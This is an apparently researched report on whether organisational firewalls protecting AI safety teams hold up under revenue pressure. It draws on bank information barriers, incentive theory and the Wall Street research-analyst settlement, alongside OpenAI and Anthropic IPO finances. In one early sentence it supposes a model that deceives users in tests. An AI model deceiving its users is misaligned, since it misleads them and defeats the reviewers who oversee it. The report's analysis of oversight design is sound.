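# Organizational firewalls inside AI companies and whether they survive revenue pressure

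## What an internal firewall is and how revenue pressure gets past it

An internal firewall is any rule or structure inside a company meant to keep revenue interests from influencing a judgement that should not depend on them. Banks had such arrangements long before software companies did, and their older name for one kind was the "Chinese wall". The protected team is the group whose judgement the firewall shields.

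At a bank, the protected team is the research analysts, who tell investors whether to buy a company's shares while another department hopes to sell that company advice on a merger. At a newspaper, it is the editors, who may have to decide whether to investigate a car dealer that buys a full-page ad every Saturday. At an online platform, it is the trust-and-safety team, which acts against fraud, abuse and harmful content and sometimes has to ban a paying advertiser. At an AI company, it may be the alignment team, which works to make AI models behave as intended and judges whether they do. That team might find, a week before a release, that the new model deceives its users in tests, after the sales department has already promised it to customers.

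The alignment team usually belongs to a wider safety team, which also tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to prevent misuse. The firewall separates these teams from monetization, which means earning income from a product's use through subscriptions, usage fees or advertising. OpenAI now sells advertising in ChatGPT, under a stated principle that ads do not influence the answers. Revenue pressure is any influence on a protected team that comes from the company's wish to earn, grow or raise capital. This definition is deliberately broad, so it includes an executive who never mentions money but wants a verdict by Friday because a funding round closes on Monday.

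Firewalls differ in what they control. An information barrier controls who may know what. A launch gate lets a named person or body block or delay a release. A revenue guardrail restricts the protected team itself by capping how much income its actions may cost the company. A team can have wide formal powers and a tight guardrail at the same time.

### The channels

Revenue pressure can get past an internal firewall through at least seven channels, most of which don't require anyone to give an order. The crudest case, and the easiest to forbid, is a sales chief ordering a reviewer to change a verdict.

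Revenue pressure can get past a firewall through information, pay or supervision. An analyst who learns that the bank wants a company's business can guess which rating would help win it. A reviewer whose bonus or shares rise with sales has a financial interest in the verdict. A manager who writes the reviewer's appraisal can influence the verdict without mentioning it. US regulators considered pay and supervision serious enough to change the rules for both in a 2003 settlement with large investment banks.

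A company can also leave a team free to form its own opinions but deny it the resources to do so. For an alignment team, the scarce resource is often computing power. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a 2024 newsletter essay, gives the example of OpenAI's superalignment team, to which the company had promised 20% of its computing power. According to the essay, the promise became untenable as capital needs and competition grew, because a company that must raise something like $100 billion has to look normal to ordinary investors. The example also illustrates the role of hiring and departures, since Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned after disagreements with the leadership. The essay is commentary and infers the motive from the outcome. Whatever happened in that case, it is plausible that when the people who object most leave, a protected team's average judgement shifts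 without any change to its rules.

A fixed launch date narrows a safety review from whether the model is safe to what reviewers can check in time. The pressure to hurry can come from the company's business plan as well as from an impatient manager. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) takes the core business plan to be AI that speeds up its own improvement, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals without such AI. He also thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would pay for safety.

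The last channel is the choice of success metrics. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo on December 3, 2026 that "time-discounted revenue" would be the company's north star. Staff should weigh a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and plan around six months rather than two years. Weekly users, the usual target of a growth team (staff whose goals are user numbers, time spent or return visits), became a "proxy metric". Long-term bets such as drug development would continue. Brockman also told staff to welcome pressures that make OpenAI a better-run company but "resist those which get in the way of the mission", according to *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears* (Faisal, 2026). That instruction expresses a good intention,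 but a firewall would also settle who decides which pressures to resist.

The sums behind the pressure are very large. OpenAI took in $13 billion in 2025 and spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures (Stan, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*, 2026). Its annualized revenue had passed $40 billion by August 2026 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears*, 2026) and ended November at about $50 billion, nearly 20% below target. That figure had hardly moved in two months, and it is partly a projection, since OpenAI combines income from active subscriptions with a forecast of a year's usage (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). The company expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and plans to list its shares in 2027. Anthropic has already listed, raising a record $81.3 billion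 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, against an offer price of $83 (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026). Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to its filing (Franzen, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, 2026). Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, 2026) is misleading, because $72.4 billion of it was non-cash charges (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the half-year's cash flow at plus $3.9 billion, but he also counts roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, which future revenue will have to cover.

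### Why separation can beat good intentions

One might hope that conscientious staff, told to care about both revenue and safety, would simply do both. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom gave a reason for doubt that does not depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. One of their examples was the schoolteacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores, and who therefore drills basic skills at the expense of curiosity and clear writing. (In 1989, they note, a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had passed pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.)

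Put an AI company's employee in the teacher's place. She divides her effort between revenue work, e₁, and safety work, e₂. Her employer sees two signals: x₁, which is measured revenue and follows e₁ closely, and x₂, a measure of safety that follows e₂ with a great deal of noise. Her pay is

a + b₁·x₁ + b₂·x₂

where a is a fixed salary and b₁ and b₂ are the bonus rates. The personal cost of her effort depends only on the total, e₁ + e₂, so an hour taken by one task is an hour lost to the other. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suppose that people like working up to a point. Someone on a flat salary therefore still puts in a decent week, and, being indifferent between the tasks, divides it as the employer asks.

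To keep the arithmetic easy, assume that the comfortable week is 40 hours and the cost of effort is (e₁ + e₂ − 40)²/2 dollars. Each hour of revenue work raises x₁ by one unit on average, and b₂ is zero. If b₁ is also zero, she works 40 hours and is willing to spend 20 of them on safety if asked. If b₁ is $2, she adds hours until the next one costs her $2, which happens at 42. But an hour of safety work costs her just as much as an hour of revenue work and earns no bonus, so she spends all 42 on revenue. The company gets two more hours of work in total but loses the 20 hours of safety work. The size of the bonus hardly matters, since even at one cent she works 40.01 hours, none of them on safety.

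Paying a bonus for safety as well would require b₂ to match b₁, because employees put their effort wherever the rate is higher. The safety measure is noisy, so this bonus would depend largely on luck, and a cautious employee would want extra salary for taking that risk. In the model, the extra salary is ½·r·b₂²·σ², where r is her aversion to risk and σ² is the variance of the safety measure. If r is 0.01 and σ² is 10,000, a b₂ of $2 costs the employer an extra $200 a week in salary, again for two additional hours. As the safety measure gets noisier, the best b₂ falls toward zero, and b₁ falls with it.

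The first remedy is flat pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the work is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best linear contract has no bonus, even if the employee does not mind risk. The second remedy is to split the job. In a version with two identical employees, they find that each task should belong to only one of them, with the hard-to-measure tasks going to one person and the easy-to-measure tasks to the other, who gets stronger incentives. In the example, a salesperson on the $2 bonus works 42 hours on revenue and a reviewer on flat pay works 40 hours on safety. The company keeps its sales incentive, and the reviewer has no financial reason to neglect safety for revenue. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that the harder someone's performance is to measure, the more outside activities the employer should forbid. This is a fair economic reason for keeping a protected team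 out of sales meetings and for some rules that look bureaucratic.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's evidence for this came from selling rather than safety work. Electronics firms tended to use salaried, in-house sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure. Managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically had no explicit bonus, while franchisees running nearly identical restaurants kept at least 90% of sales. Both patterns fit the theory, though other theories could fit them too.

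The example is stark because it assumes she is indifferent between the two tasks, and alignment researchers rarely are. Suppose instead that she values the first hour of safety work at $4, and each further hour at ten cents less. With no revenue bonus, she now gives safety all 40 hours. At a bonus of $1 she gives it 30, at $2 she gives it 20, and at $4 none. Because of her intrinsic motivation, her safety hours fall gradually as the bonus rises instead of all at once. That motivation protects safety work against small incentives, but only weakly against large ones, such as when a company's shares jump by a third in a morning.

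Complementary tasks also weaken the argument. If revenue work makes safety work easier (say, because fixing customers' problems shows a researcher where the model fails), then rewarding revenue work also encourages safety work, and the best b₁ goes up. But this applies only when the complementarity is in the employee's own effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom are explicit that complementarity in the value of the output has no similar effect. So even if safety is good for business, the incentive problem remains, because the employee is still paid only for revenue work.

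They also concede that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide up work. It is hard to make one person responsible for writing a piece of code quickly and another for writing it carefully, and much of alignment work may be like that. A larger gap for this report is that the model assumes the employer wants the safety work done and only has to get an employee to do it. Flat pay and a separate job will produce an honest verdict from the reviewer, but they cannot make the chief executive accept it.

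### Telling whether a firewall held

A company can reject its firewall's decisions, so an organization chart is poor evidence that the firewall works. Four questions are more informative. Did the firewall exist on paper before the dispute began? Did a decision with real income at stake ever reach it? Did the decision go against revenue? Did the firewall survive? A firewall held if it produced a decision that cost the company revenue and stayed in place afterwards. It eroded if the company overruled, narrowed or dissolved it. Many firewalls have done neither because no decision with real income at stake has reached them, and those are untested, however well drafted.

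The fourth question matters because a company can accept one expensive refusal and then quietly prevent another. The third needs care because a reviewer who approves a profitable release may have bowed to pressure or may have correctly judged the model safe, and outsiders can't easily tell which. An approval alone is therefore not evidence either way. Brockman's memo shows strong pressure on what staff choose to work on, but neither Constantin nor Faisal reports that it overturned a protected team's decision, so it doesn't count as erosion by this standard.

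The public record is also a biased sample. When a company overrules its safety staff, some of them resign, sue or call a reporter. When a launch gate delays a product by a month and everyone goes back to work, there is no story. Suppose a firewall held in 80 of 100 costly decisions. If half of the failures and one in twenty of the successes become public, outsiders see ten failures and four successes, and conclude that firewalls usually fail. In the other direction, companies advertise refusals that make them look good, and contracts can keep former staff quiet. Interconnects cites OpenAI's strict non-disparagement agreements as a reason to think there were more disputes than outsiders heard about. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so a tally of known cases can't show how often firewalls fail, though a single well-documented failure can still show which channel the pressure came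 through. Estimating the failure rate requires records collected regardless of outcome, such as every rating a bank's analysts issued before and after a rule changed.

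## Information barriers between departments of a bank

Economists can use records of bank trading to test whether an information barrier leaks, without waiting for a scandal. German supervisors, for instance, have collected every trade that banks made, suspicious or not.

The barrier exists because a bank learns its customers' secrets in the ordinary course of business. Loan contracts commonly oblige a borrower to tell the bank about important changes, and a company planning a takeover often has to ask a bank for the money first. Another department of the same bank may be trading the shares of the companies involved. A takeover target's share price rises by 20% on average on the day of the announcement, according to Newswise, so a trader who heard about the loan request could make a lot of money at the expense of people who hadn't. Insider trading law forbids this. But a large bank nearly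 always holds somebody's secret, and if knowledge in one department counted as knowledge in all of them, the bank could hardly trade at all. EU law therefore lets a bank trade a borrower's shares while its lending department holds inside information, if effective internal arrangements keep that information from the traders.

Congress made such arrangements compulsory in the United States in 1988. The law, now Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, requires every broker-dealer (a firm that trades securities for customers or for itself) to "establish, maintain, and enforce" written procedures against the misuse of material nonpublic information, meaning facts that would matter to an investor but that the market does not have. If an employee trades illegally and the firm's neglect of its procedures contributed substantially, the firm can owe a million dollars or three times the profit,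 whichever is greater. A barrier therefore protects the bank as well as the market, which gives the bank a strong reason to have written procedures but perhaps a weaker reason to make them effective.

### One merger, from first call to announcement

Soon after the law passed, staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, reviewed 23 firms. According to the SEC's *Broker-Dealer Policies and Procedures Designed to Segment the Flow* (1990), all of them kept departments physically apart, limited access to files and computers, and used code names for sensitive projects. Firms now sort their staff into a private side, which routinely handles clients' secrets, and a public side, which sells, trades or publishes research. A compliance unit called the control room collects these secrets from every department and keeps lists of the securities they concern. The physical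 separation can be weaker than it sounds. Some private-side areas had glass walls, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary of the SEC's 2012 report on 19 brokerage firms.

Suppose Alder, a chemicals company, calls its investment bank in March to talk about growing by acquisition. The conversation is too vague to move anyone's share price, so nothing happens yet. In April Alder names the company it wants, a listed rival called Birch. The banker must now recognize this as inside information and report it to the control room. Barrack, Moskowitz-Hesse and Richards (2020), in *Protecting Firm and Client Information*, call the business staff the first and arguably most important line of defense. Some banks have waited to report until the client signs an engagement letter, but SEC staff objected in 1990 that banks often have the inside information well before then.

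The control room puts Birch on the watch list, which only compliance staff and a few senior people may see. Compliance uses the list to review trades in Birch by the bank and its employees, starting with the past 5 to 30 business days and then checking each new day's trades. The list usually does not stop anyone from trading. The bank's market makers, who stand ready to buy and sell Birch for customers, continue because a sudden withdrawal would signal to the market that the bank knew something. Some banks instruct them to stay passive and only take the other side of trades that customers bring.

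In May the bankers want to know what Birch's factories are worth, and the person who knows is a research analyst on the public side. A casual question would give the secret away, since an analyst who has heard rumors can infer the deal from a call by the merger department. So the bank brings the analyst over the wall. Compliance approves the crossing in advance, a supervisor contacts the analyst, and the control room records the analyst's name. From then on compliance monitors the analyst as a temporary member of the merger team. In 1990 the SEC staff found firms where the investment bankers decided on crossings alone, or where compliance kept no record of them. The staff also described how larger firms handled an analyst who already had a report on the company ready to publish. Compliance could not ban the report without revealing why, so these firms stalled by saying that the reviewer was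 busy with more urgent work.

By July the deal is about to become public, and Birch moves to the restricted list, which the whole firm can see. This list generally bans trading by the bank for itself, trading by employees, and any trade that a broker suggests to a customer. After the announcement, some compliance departments review the previous 30 business days again. Birch should stay on a list while the bank is working on the deal, and the 2012 examiners saw a gap at firms that removed companies as soon as the news was out.

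Many of these controls serve to hide that the bank is using them, because a trading ban, a delayed report or an unexpected question can reveal confidential information.

### How much gets through

In *Know Your Customer*, Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber (2023) joined Germany's register of large loans to the log of every trade by banks with a German license from 2012 to 2017. Supervisors had never linked the two. The study examined 47 banks' trades in the shares of 618 listed companies in the two weeks before 39,994 pieces of corporate news. A bank counted as a company's relationship bank if it was the company's largest lender or supplied at least a quarter of its loans. The study compared relationship banks with other banks ahead of the same news, and compared each bank's trades in its borrowers with its trades in other companies in the same industry.

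The clearest results concern unscheduled earnings news, which is hard to predict by honest research. Before good news, relationship banks bought extra shares worth 0.20 basis points of the company's stock (a basis point is a hundredth of one percent). Before bad news, they sold an extra 0.07 basis points. These positions are small. In a company of the sample's average size, €2.2 billion, 0.20 basis points is about €44,000. But the trades were well timed. A bank trading at random would trade in the right direction before the news and reverse the trade afterward 25% of the time. Around the larger surprises, banks without a lending relationship did this 25.8% of the time, and a relationship added 6.2 percentage points.

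Two findings count against the explanation that banks trade their borrowers' shares well simply because they lend to companies they understand. The banks' advantage disappeared when the lending relationship ended, although expertise should have lasted longer. Also, when a borrower shared an event, such as a merger, with a company that was not the bank's client, the bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade that other company's shares successfully, but it had no advantage around the other company's remaining news. The extra trading profit was roughly €400,000 per lending relationship per quarter, or about €4.4 million per quarter for a bank with the average 11 borrowers.

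Earlier studies reached similar conclusions. Massa and Rehman (2008), in *Information flows within financial conglomerates*, found that after a loan, mutual funds in the lending bank's group increased their stakes in the borrower by far more than unaffiliated funds did. These affiliated funds also tended to buy borrowers whose shares later did unusually well and sell those whose shares later did badly. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, list eight studies that found breaches, including Nejat Seyhun's 2008 study of securities firms. In a later paper, *Eliminating Conflicts of Interests in Banks*, Avci, Schipani and Seyhun judge that 85 years of public policy on banks' conflicts of interest have had limited success.

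Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu reached the opposite result in 2012. According to Haselmann and colleagues, they examined both trading by clients of investment banks advising on corporate deals and the banks' own market making, and found little sign of informed trading before takeovers or earnings announcements. They argued that their trade-level data cast doubt on studies using coarser records, typically quarterly snapshots of holdings.

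Lee and colleagues also found a barrier that worked. They studied 20 million trades in the Israeli shekel between January 2019 and March 2024, focusing on days when a currency dealer made an exceptionally large trade, a sign that it probably knew something valuable. If the dealer had tipped off an investment fund in its own banking group, the fund's trading should have jumped relative to that of unconnected funds. They detected no such jump. Trading did jump at outside funds that regularly dealt with the same dealer, by 0.76 standard deviations of daily volume. When a fund rather than a dealer made the large trade, other funds in its group, with no barrier between them, increased their trading by at least 1.80 standard deviations. The margin of error in the test of dealers tipping funds allows for a rise of up to 0.53 standard deviations, so the test could have missed a moderate leak, but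 not a rise close to 1.80.

Griffin's team and Haselmann's may have reached different findings because they studied different people using different confidential information. Griffin's team studied advisers, their clients and their market makers, while Haselmann's German study covered lenders trading on their own books. Both teams had data on individual trades, so coarse data cannot explain the gap. The size of the news may also matter, because banks may fear detection when they trade on conspicuous events such as takeovers. Haselmann's team found no effect for news that moved a share price by more than 10%, the range that contained almost all the insider cases the German supervisor disclosed. But fear of detection is only a partial explanation, because relationship banks did buy ahead of merger news, particularly when the borrower was the target or the seller.

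The shekel dealers and funds were also separate firms that almost never traded with each other, whereas German lending and trading desks belong to the same bank and, by regulation, share a central risk department. Lee and colleagues add that the German data end in 2017, when US reforms adopted after the 2008 financial crisis were still taking effect. It is therefore plausible that barriers hold best when units have little reason to talk to each other and a regulator is watching, and that they leak when the secrets are routine and the gains are modest.

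None of these leaks fits neatly into the test of whether a firewall held or eroded. The German barriers stayed in place and nobody overruled them, but the information apparently got past them anyway.

### Where the barriers break

A bank needs someone to run all its departments, and that person sits above the wall between them. The SEC (2012) reported that at some firms a senior executive could see one unit's confidential information while overseeing another unit that could profit from it, with few if any restrictions. The consulting firm McKinsey is a clearer example of the same problem. Its affiliate MIO, which invests money for current and former McKinsey partners and staff, put hundreds of millions of dollars into companies that McKinsey was advising. Some of the partners who oversaw those investments also knew clients' confidential information, such as financial results and planned bankruptcies.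 According to A&O Shearman's *Consulting Firm Settles Allegations That It Had Inadequate Procedures*, MIO's written policies allowed for this because they classed such partners as "above the wall". The SEC announced an $18 million penalty in November 2021 (SEC, 2021).

Risk managers also sit above the wall, because a bank whose lending and trading desks both have large exposures to one company needs someone to add them up. Suppose the trading desk has bet against a borrower's shares, and the lending side learns that good news is coming. A risk manager who tells the trading desk to cut its position has revealed something, even without giving a reason. Consistent with this, Haselmann and colleagues found that relationship banks closed out bets against their borrowers before good news and sold down existing holdings before bad news. A direct tip from a loan officer would produce the same trades,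 so this does not prove that risk managers were the channel.

Personal ties are harder to regulate than reporting lines. The leaks that Massa and Rehman found came largely from funds located close to the lending bank, which suggests that acquaintances were talking. In 2012 the SEC's examiners found a significant number of undocumented conversations between employees with confidential information and employees in sales or trading. According to Proskauer, firms considered such contacts too numerous to record and relied on general prohibitions and self-reporting.

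The people who benefit can also make their gains hard to notice. The German relationship banks built their successful positions from many small trades instead of a few large ones, and did so only while the loan lasted. Concealment is not the only possible motive, since splitting an order also keeps the price from moving against the buyer. Other traders seem to have noticed before the supervisors did. When relationship banks traded borrowers' shares directly with a counterparty who knew their identity, they got worse prices than on an anonymous exchange. The difference was about 22% of the usual gap between buying and selling prices.

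Compliance staff can review the right trade and still fail to act on it. Barrack and colleagues describe a Wells Fargo broker who learned from a customer that a private equity firm was going to buy Burger King, and who made $175,000 on the information. No barrier inside Wells Fargo could have stopped the customer from talking, but compliance staff did examine the trade. They noticed that it fell within ten days of the announcement and that the broker worked in Burger King's home city, and they closed the file. They also kept no records of reviews that ended without findings, so the company could not show that it had been enforcing its policy, and it paid $5 million.

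### A one-way barrier for a safety team

A safety team at an AI company could not work behind a barrier like a bank's, because product staff hold much of what it needs to know to judge a model, including how engineers trained it, what went wrong in testing and what customers have done with it. The only sensible barrier would be one-way, letting facts about the model and its use flow freely to the safety team but keeping out revenue forecasts, sales deadlines and the names of impatient customers. The nearest parallel is a bank's risk manager, though banks worry that risk managers will disclose confidential information, whereas an AI company would worry about its reviewers receiving commercial information.

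How many people will use a model, and for what, affects how much harm it can do, but is also a clue to how much money it will make. The safety team should see the user numbers but not the prices. Deadlines are easier to handle, because the company can ask the team how long its tests will take before anyone mentions a launch date. For doubtful cases, the company would need something like a bank's control room, with a person outside both sales and safety who decides what information may pass between them and records the decision.

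The banks' experience suggests several ways a one-way barrier could fail. Reviewers asked to "look at this one first" would learn which model the sales department is waiting for, much as a banker's question tips off an analyst. The head of the safety team would probably sit in executive meetings, above the wall. Keeping that person out would protect the verdict but somewhat reduce the team's influence. Staff may also know a great deal already from messages such as Brockman's revenue memo to OpenAI's employees. A one-way barrier can hide what a week's delay to a particular model would cost, but not the company's need for money. It also doesn't remove the influence of a reviewer's own shares or of the manager who writes the appraisal.

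A leak between departments of an AI company would also be difficult to audit. Haselmann and colleagues needed about 168 million trades to find leaks worth a few million euros a quarter per bank, and they could check each trade against what the share price did next. A reviewer who hears about a deadline and reads an ambiguous test result a little more favorably leaves no comparable record to check.

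A more basic objection is that people who don't know what a decision costs make bad decisions. A safety team that knows nothing about the finances might hold up a valuable product for three weeks to rule out a trivial risk, or insist on an expensive fix when a cheap one would work nearly as well. If it does this often, executives will learn to ignore it. Delay can also hurt users, for example when the product helps hospitals.

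This objection is a good one against a team that makes the whole decision without knowing the costs, but it is much weaker against a team that only estimates the danger, since the probability that a model helps someone build a weapon does not depend on the model's sales. The company could have the team write down its estimate before anyone weighs it against the costs. Harm to users from delay is also a legitimate consideration, and reviewers can learn about it without seeing a revenue forecast.

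The division is imperfect because the team must ration its time, and it needs some idea of what a delay would cost to decide whether another test is worth running. Wall-crossing offers a partial solution. After the team has signed its first finding, one named member could learn the costs, on the record, and help choose among the possible fixes. Members who had not crossed would keep control of the finding, and any later change to it would be recorded with a date and a name.

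## Separate pay and supervision for bank research analysts

A company with an information barrier must still decide who pays its reviewers and who appraises them. At Wall Street banks in the late 1990s, investment bankers influenced research analysts' pay and appraisals, and some analysts publicly recommended shares that they ridiculed in private. Regulators responded with the Global Research Analyst Settlement, whose court-ordered rules bound twelve large banks starting in 2003 or 2004. Economists have since compared those banks with others that did not sign the settlement, so the evidence on this firewall is unusually good.

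### How analysts came to depend on bankers

Investors used to pay for a bank's research indirectly, through commissions on their trades. After the United States deregulated commissions in 1975, Wall Street firms began to pay analysts out of investment banking income. Investment bankers earn fees by selling a company's new shares to the public and by advising on mergers, and a company choosing a bank for this work would prefer one whose analyst viewed it favorably. An analyst could therefore earn a bonus by helping to win a deal, or cost colleagues a large fee by publishing an honest but unfavorable report.

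Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained about analysts' rosy reports in 1999 and called the complaint an "early warning signal", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Analysts’ Rosy Reports Draw SEC Chief’s Fire*. Laura Unger, who later became acting chair, cited research in which 99.1% of brokerage recommendations were "strong buy", "buy" or "hold", according to Investment Executive's *SEC warns against analyst conflicts of interest*.

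That figure alone doesn't prove dishonesty, since many people were sincerely wrong about internet companies. Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, obtained stronger evidence after he began investigating Merrill Lynch in 2001: emails by Henry Blodget, its well-known internet analyst. In December 1999 Blodget had set a price target of $300 for CMGI, an internet investment company whose shares traded at $120 to $160. CMGI was rapidly buying other companies, which made it a regular source of banking fees. In one email Blodget wrote, "This is going all the way to 5", according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002). By June 2002 the shares traded at less than a dollar. In other emails, Merrill analysts called banking clients "dogs" or "disasters".

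Merrill paid $100 million to settle with the states, without admitting wrongdoing. Regulators jointly investigated the large banks and settled with ten of them in April 2003. They alleged that bankers had improperly influenced research at all ten from about mid-1999 to mid-2001 or later, and that Merrill, Credit Suisse First Boston and Salomon Smith Barney had published fraudulent reports. The banks neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

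### What the banks agreed to

Accounts of the settlement put its cost at either $875 million or about $1.4 billion, depending on whether they include payments for independent research and investor education. According to the SEC's *Ten of Nation's Top Investment Firms Settle Enforcement Actions* (2003), the ten banks owed $487.5 million in penalties and $387.5 million in disgorgement (giving up improper gains), for a total of $875 million, including $100 million that Merrill had already paid. They also owed $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education, which brought the total to $1,387.5 million.

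The SEC (2003) gave a third figure, $894 million, when it announced that a court had approved the deal. The extra $19 million came from two analysts, Blodget ($4 million) and Salomon's Jack Grubman ($15 million), whom regulators also barred from the industry for life. Posner, a lawyer at Cooley, wondered whether those sums amounted to even one year's bonus. The three totals exclude Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners, which joined the deal in 2004 and brought the number of banks to twelve.

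The SEC's *Addendum A*, attached to the court judgments, sets out the rules. In the version for Deutsche Bank, research could not report to investment banking, directly or indirectly. The two department heads could share a boss only if that person had no direct responsibility for banking. Research had to have its own legal and compliance staff and separate offices, and bankers could have no part in analysts' appraisals.

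Bankers also lost any say over analysts' pay, which could not depend on banking revenue. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measures of quality and accuracy, such as how the analyst's ratings and forecasts compared with those of other firms. Managers had to write the criteria down in advance and document each decision, and a board committee reviewed the process every year. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model, flat pay is better when nobody can measure the important task well. The regulators could try to measure the quality of analysts' research because share prices eventually give some indication of whether a rating was good.

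Two forms of revenue pressure remained. Analysts' pay could depend on the whole firm's results, including banking, much as company shares give an AI safety researcher a stake in sales. The bank could also use its sales staff's opinions to judge the quality of research. Sales staff earn money when customers trade, so they probably prefer reports that persuade customers to trade.

The research budget had a similar rule. Senior managers outside banking set it without bankers' input and without regard to the banking revenue that research might help bring in, though they could consider the firm's total revenue. Bankers also could not influence which companies analysts covered. If the firm stopped covering a company, it normally had to publish a final report explaining why, which made it harder to suppress an unwelcome opinion by ending coverage.

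Analysts could not attend sales pitches to prospective banking clients, or roadshows, where a company promotes its new shares to investors. They could discuss business with bankers only under supervision, though other conversations were unrestricted. For example, a banker who wanted to know whether a retailer was ready to sell shares to the public had to ask through research management or with a lawyer or compliance officer present, an arrangement known as chaperoning. When the bank's deal-approval committee wanted the analyst's opinion, the bankers on the deal could attend, but the analyst also had to have a chance to speak without them.

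Other terms helped investors judge the research. Each bank had to warn on the first page of every report that it "does and seeks to do business with companies covered in its research reports". It also had to publish its analysts' ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts every quarter. For five years, it had to pay for research from at least three independent providers, chosen by an outside consultant, and offer that research to customers. Customers' trade confirmations generally had to show any independent rating alongside the bank's own.

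Finally, each bank had to hire an independent monitor to check that it was complying with these requirements. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without the SEC staff's approval, and could not offer them other work for three years afterwards. These terms made the monitor considerably more independent than a bank's own compliance department.

Banks carried out the same terms quite differently. Each had to set up a committee to review changes in ratings. Piorkowski (2024) cites accounts that Morgan Stanley's committee often sent reports back for revision, which annoyed analysts, while committees at other banks treated the review as a formality.

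### Whether the ratings changed

The strongest evidence comes from Shane Corwin, Stephannie Larocque and Michael Stegemoller, who studied recommendations from 1998 to 2009. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque 2017) explains their method. They calculated each analyst's relative recommendation by subtracting the median rating of all analysts covering the company from that analyst's rating. If most analysts rate a company "hold" and one rates it a step higher, that analyst's relative recommendation is plus one. They counted an analyst as affiliated if the analyst's bank had sold the company's shares or bonds to investors or advised it on a merger. The affiliation bias is the average difference in relative recommendations between affiliated and unaffiliated analysts.

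Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too generous, both at the banks that later signed it and at other banks. Afterwards, the bias at the twelve sanctioned banks fell by as much as 81% and had disappeared by the end of the period. It remained strong at the other banks, where affiliated analysts still gave more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts did.

This comparison is probably the closest thing to a controlled test of a firewall. Looking only at the sanctioned banks before and after 2003 would tell us little, because within a few years share prices had crashed, investors had become suspicious and Congress had passed new laws. The other banks went through the same events and also came under new industry rules, which the SEC approved in May 2002. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron and Stock Analyst Objectivity*, these rules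 were to stop analysts from reporting directly to investment bankers and from taking pay for specific deals.

To see how the comparison works, suppose that the bias starts at 0.20 rating steps in both groups. It then falls to 0.04 at the sanctioned banks and to 0.18 at the others. The crash, the laws and the industry rules account for the drop of 0.02 that both groups share, and the settlement accounts for the remaining 0.14. (These numbers are invented, apart from the rough size of the fall at sanctioned banks.)

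The calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, which is uncertain because regulators did not choose the twelve banks at random. Sanctioned banks may have faced more scrutiny from customers and reporters regardless of the settlement's terms. The settlement also combined structural separation with fines, bad publicity and an outside monitor, and the study's results do not separate their effects. Larocque attributes the improvement to the worse consequences expected for publishing biased research, an explanation based more on deterrence than on reporting lines. In support of that view, *Changes in Analysts’ Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* (Call, Sharp and Wong, 2019) found that analysts lowered their recommendations after regulators sanctioned their firm, even relative to other analysts covering the same companies.

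Deterrence doesn't explain everything, though. At the sanctioned banks, only analysts who had worked there before the settlement remained biased. At the other banks, both old and new analysts were biased. Fear of another fine should affect a bank's old and new analysts about equally. Larocque suggests that the sanctioned banks changed their culture, hiring or training. Separation plausibly helped by letting research managers choose and train their own analysts.

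The bias continued at the unsanctioned banks, even though industry rules had already separated their analysts from bankers in reporting lines and deal-related pay. This result is the more troubling one for anyone designing a firewall, because a company that copies a sanctioned bank's organization chart without the monitor or the threat of punishment may well end up with the same bias.

Earlier research was more favorable to the industry rules. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that after the settlement and the related rules, affiliated analysts were no more likely than others to issue optimistic recommendations, but were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. The two studies' findings differ partly because they define affiliation differently. In an earlier version of the 2009 paper, Wang and Kadan looked at whether a brokerage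 had helped sell the company's shares, whereas Larocque's team also counted bonds and merger advice. Larocque's team also separated sanctioned banks from the rest, and an average across both groups can hide a failure in one.

Kadan and colleagues also found that recommendations became less informative to investors overall, so analysts can become less biased but less useful on average. Optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many brokerages had also moved from five rating categories to three, which leaves less room for fine distinctions.

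There is also some doubt about how much damage the bias did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, agree that it was real and especially strong during the internet bubble, but they find that prices and trading volumes responded to upgrades and downgrades as though investors already knew which analysts had conflicts and discounted their opinions. That is reassuring about the market as a whole, but less so about individual customers who took a "buy" rating at face value.

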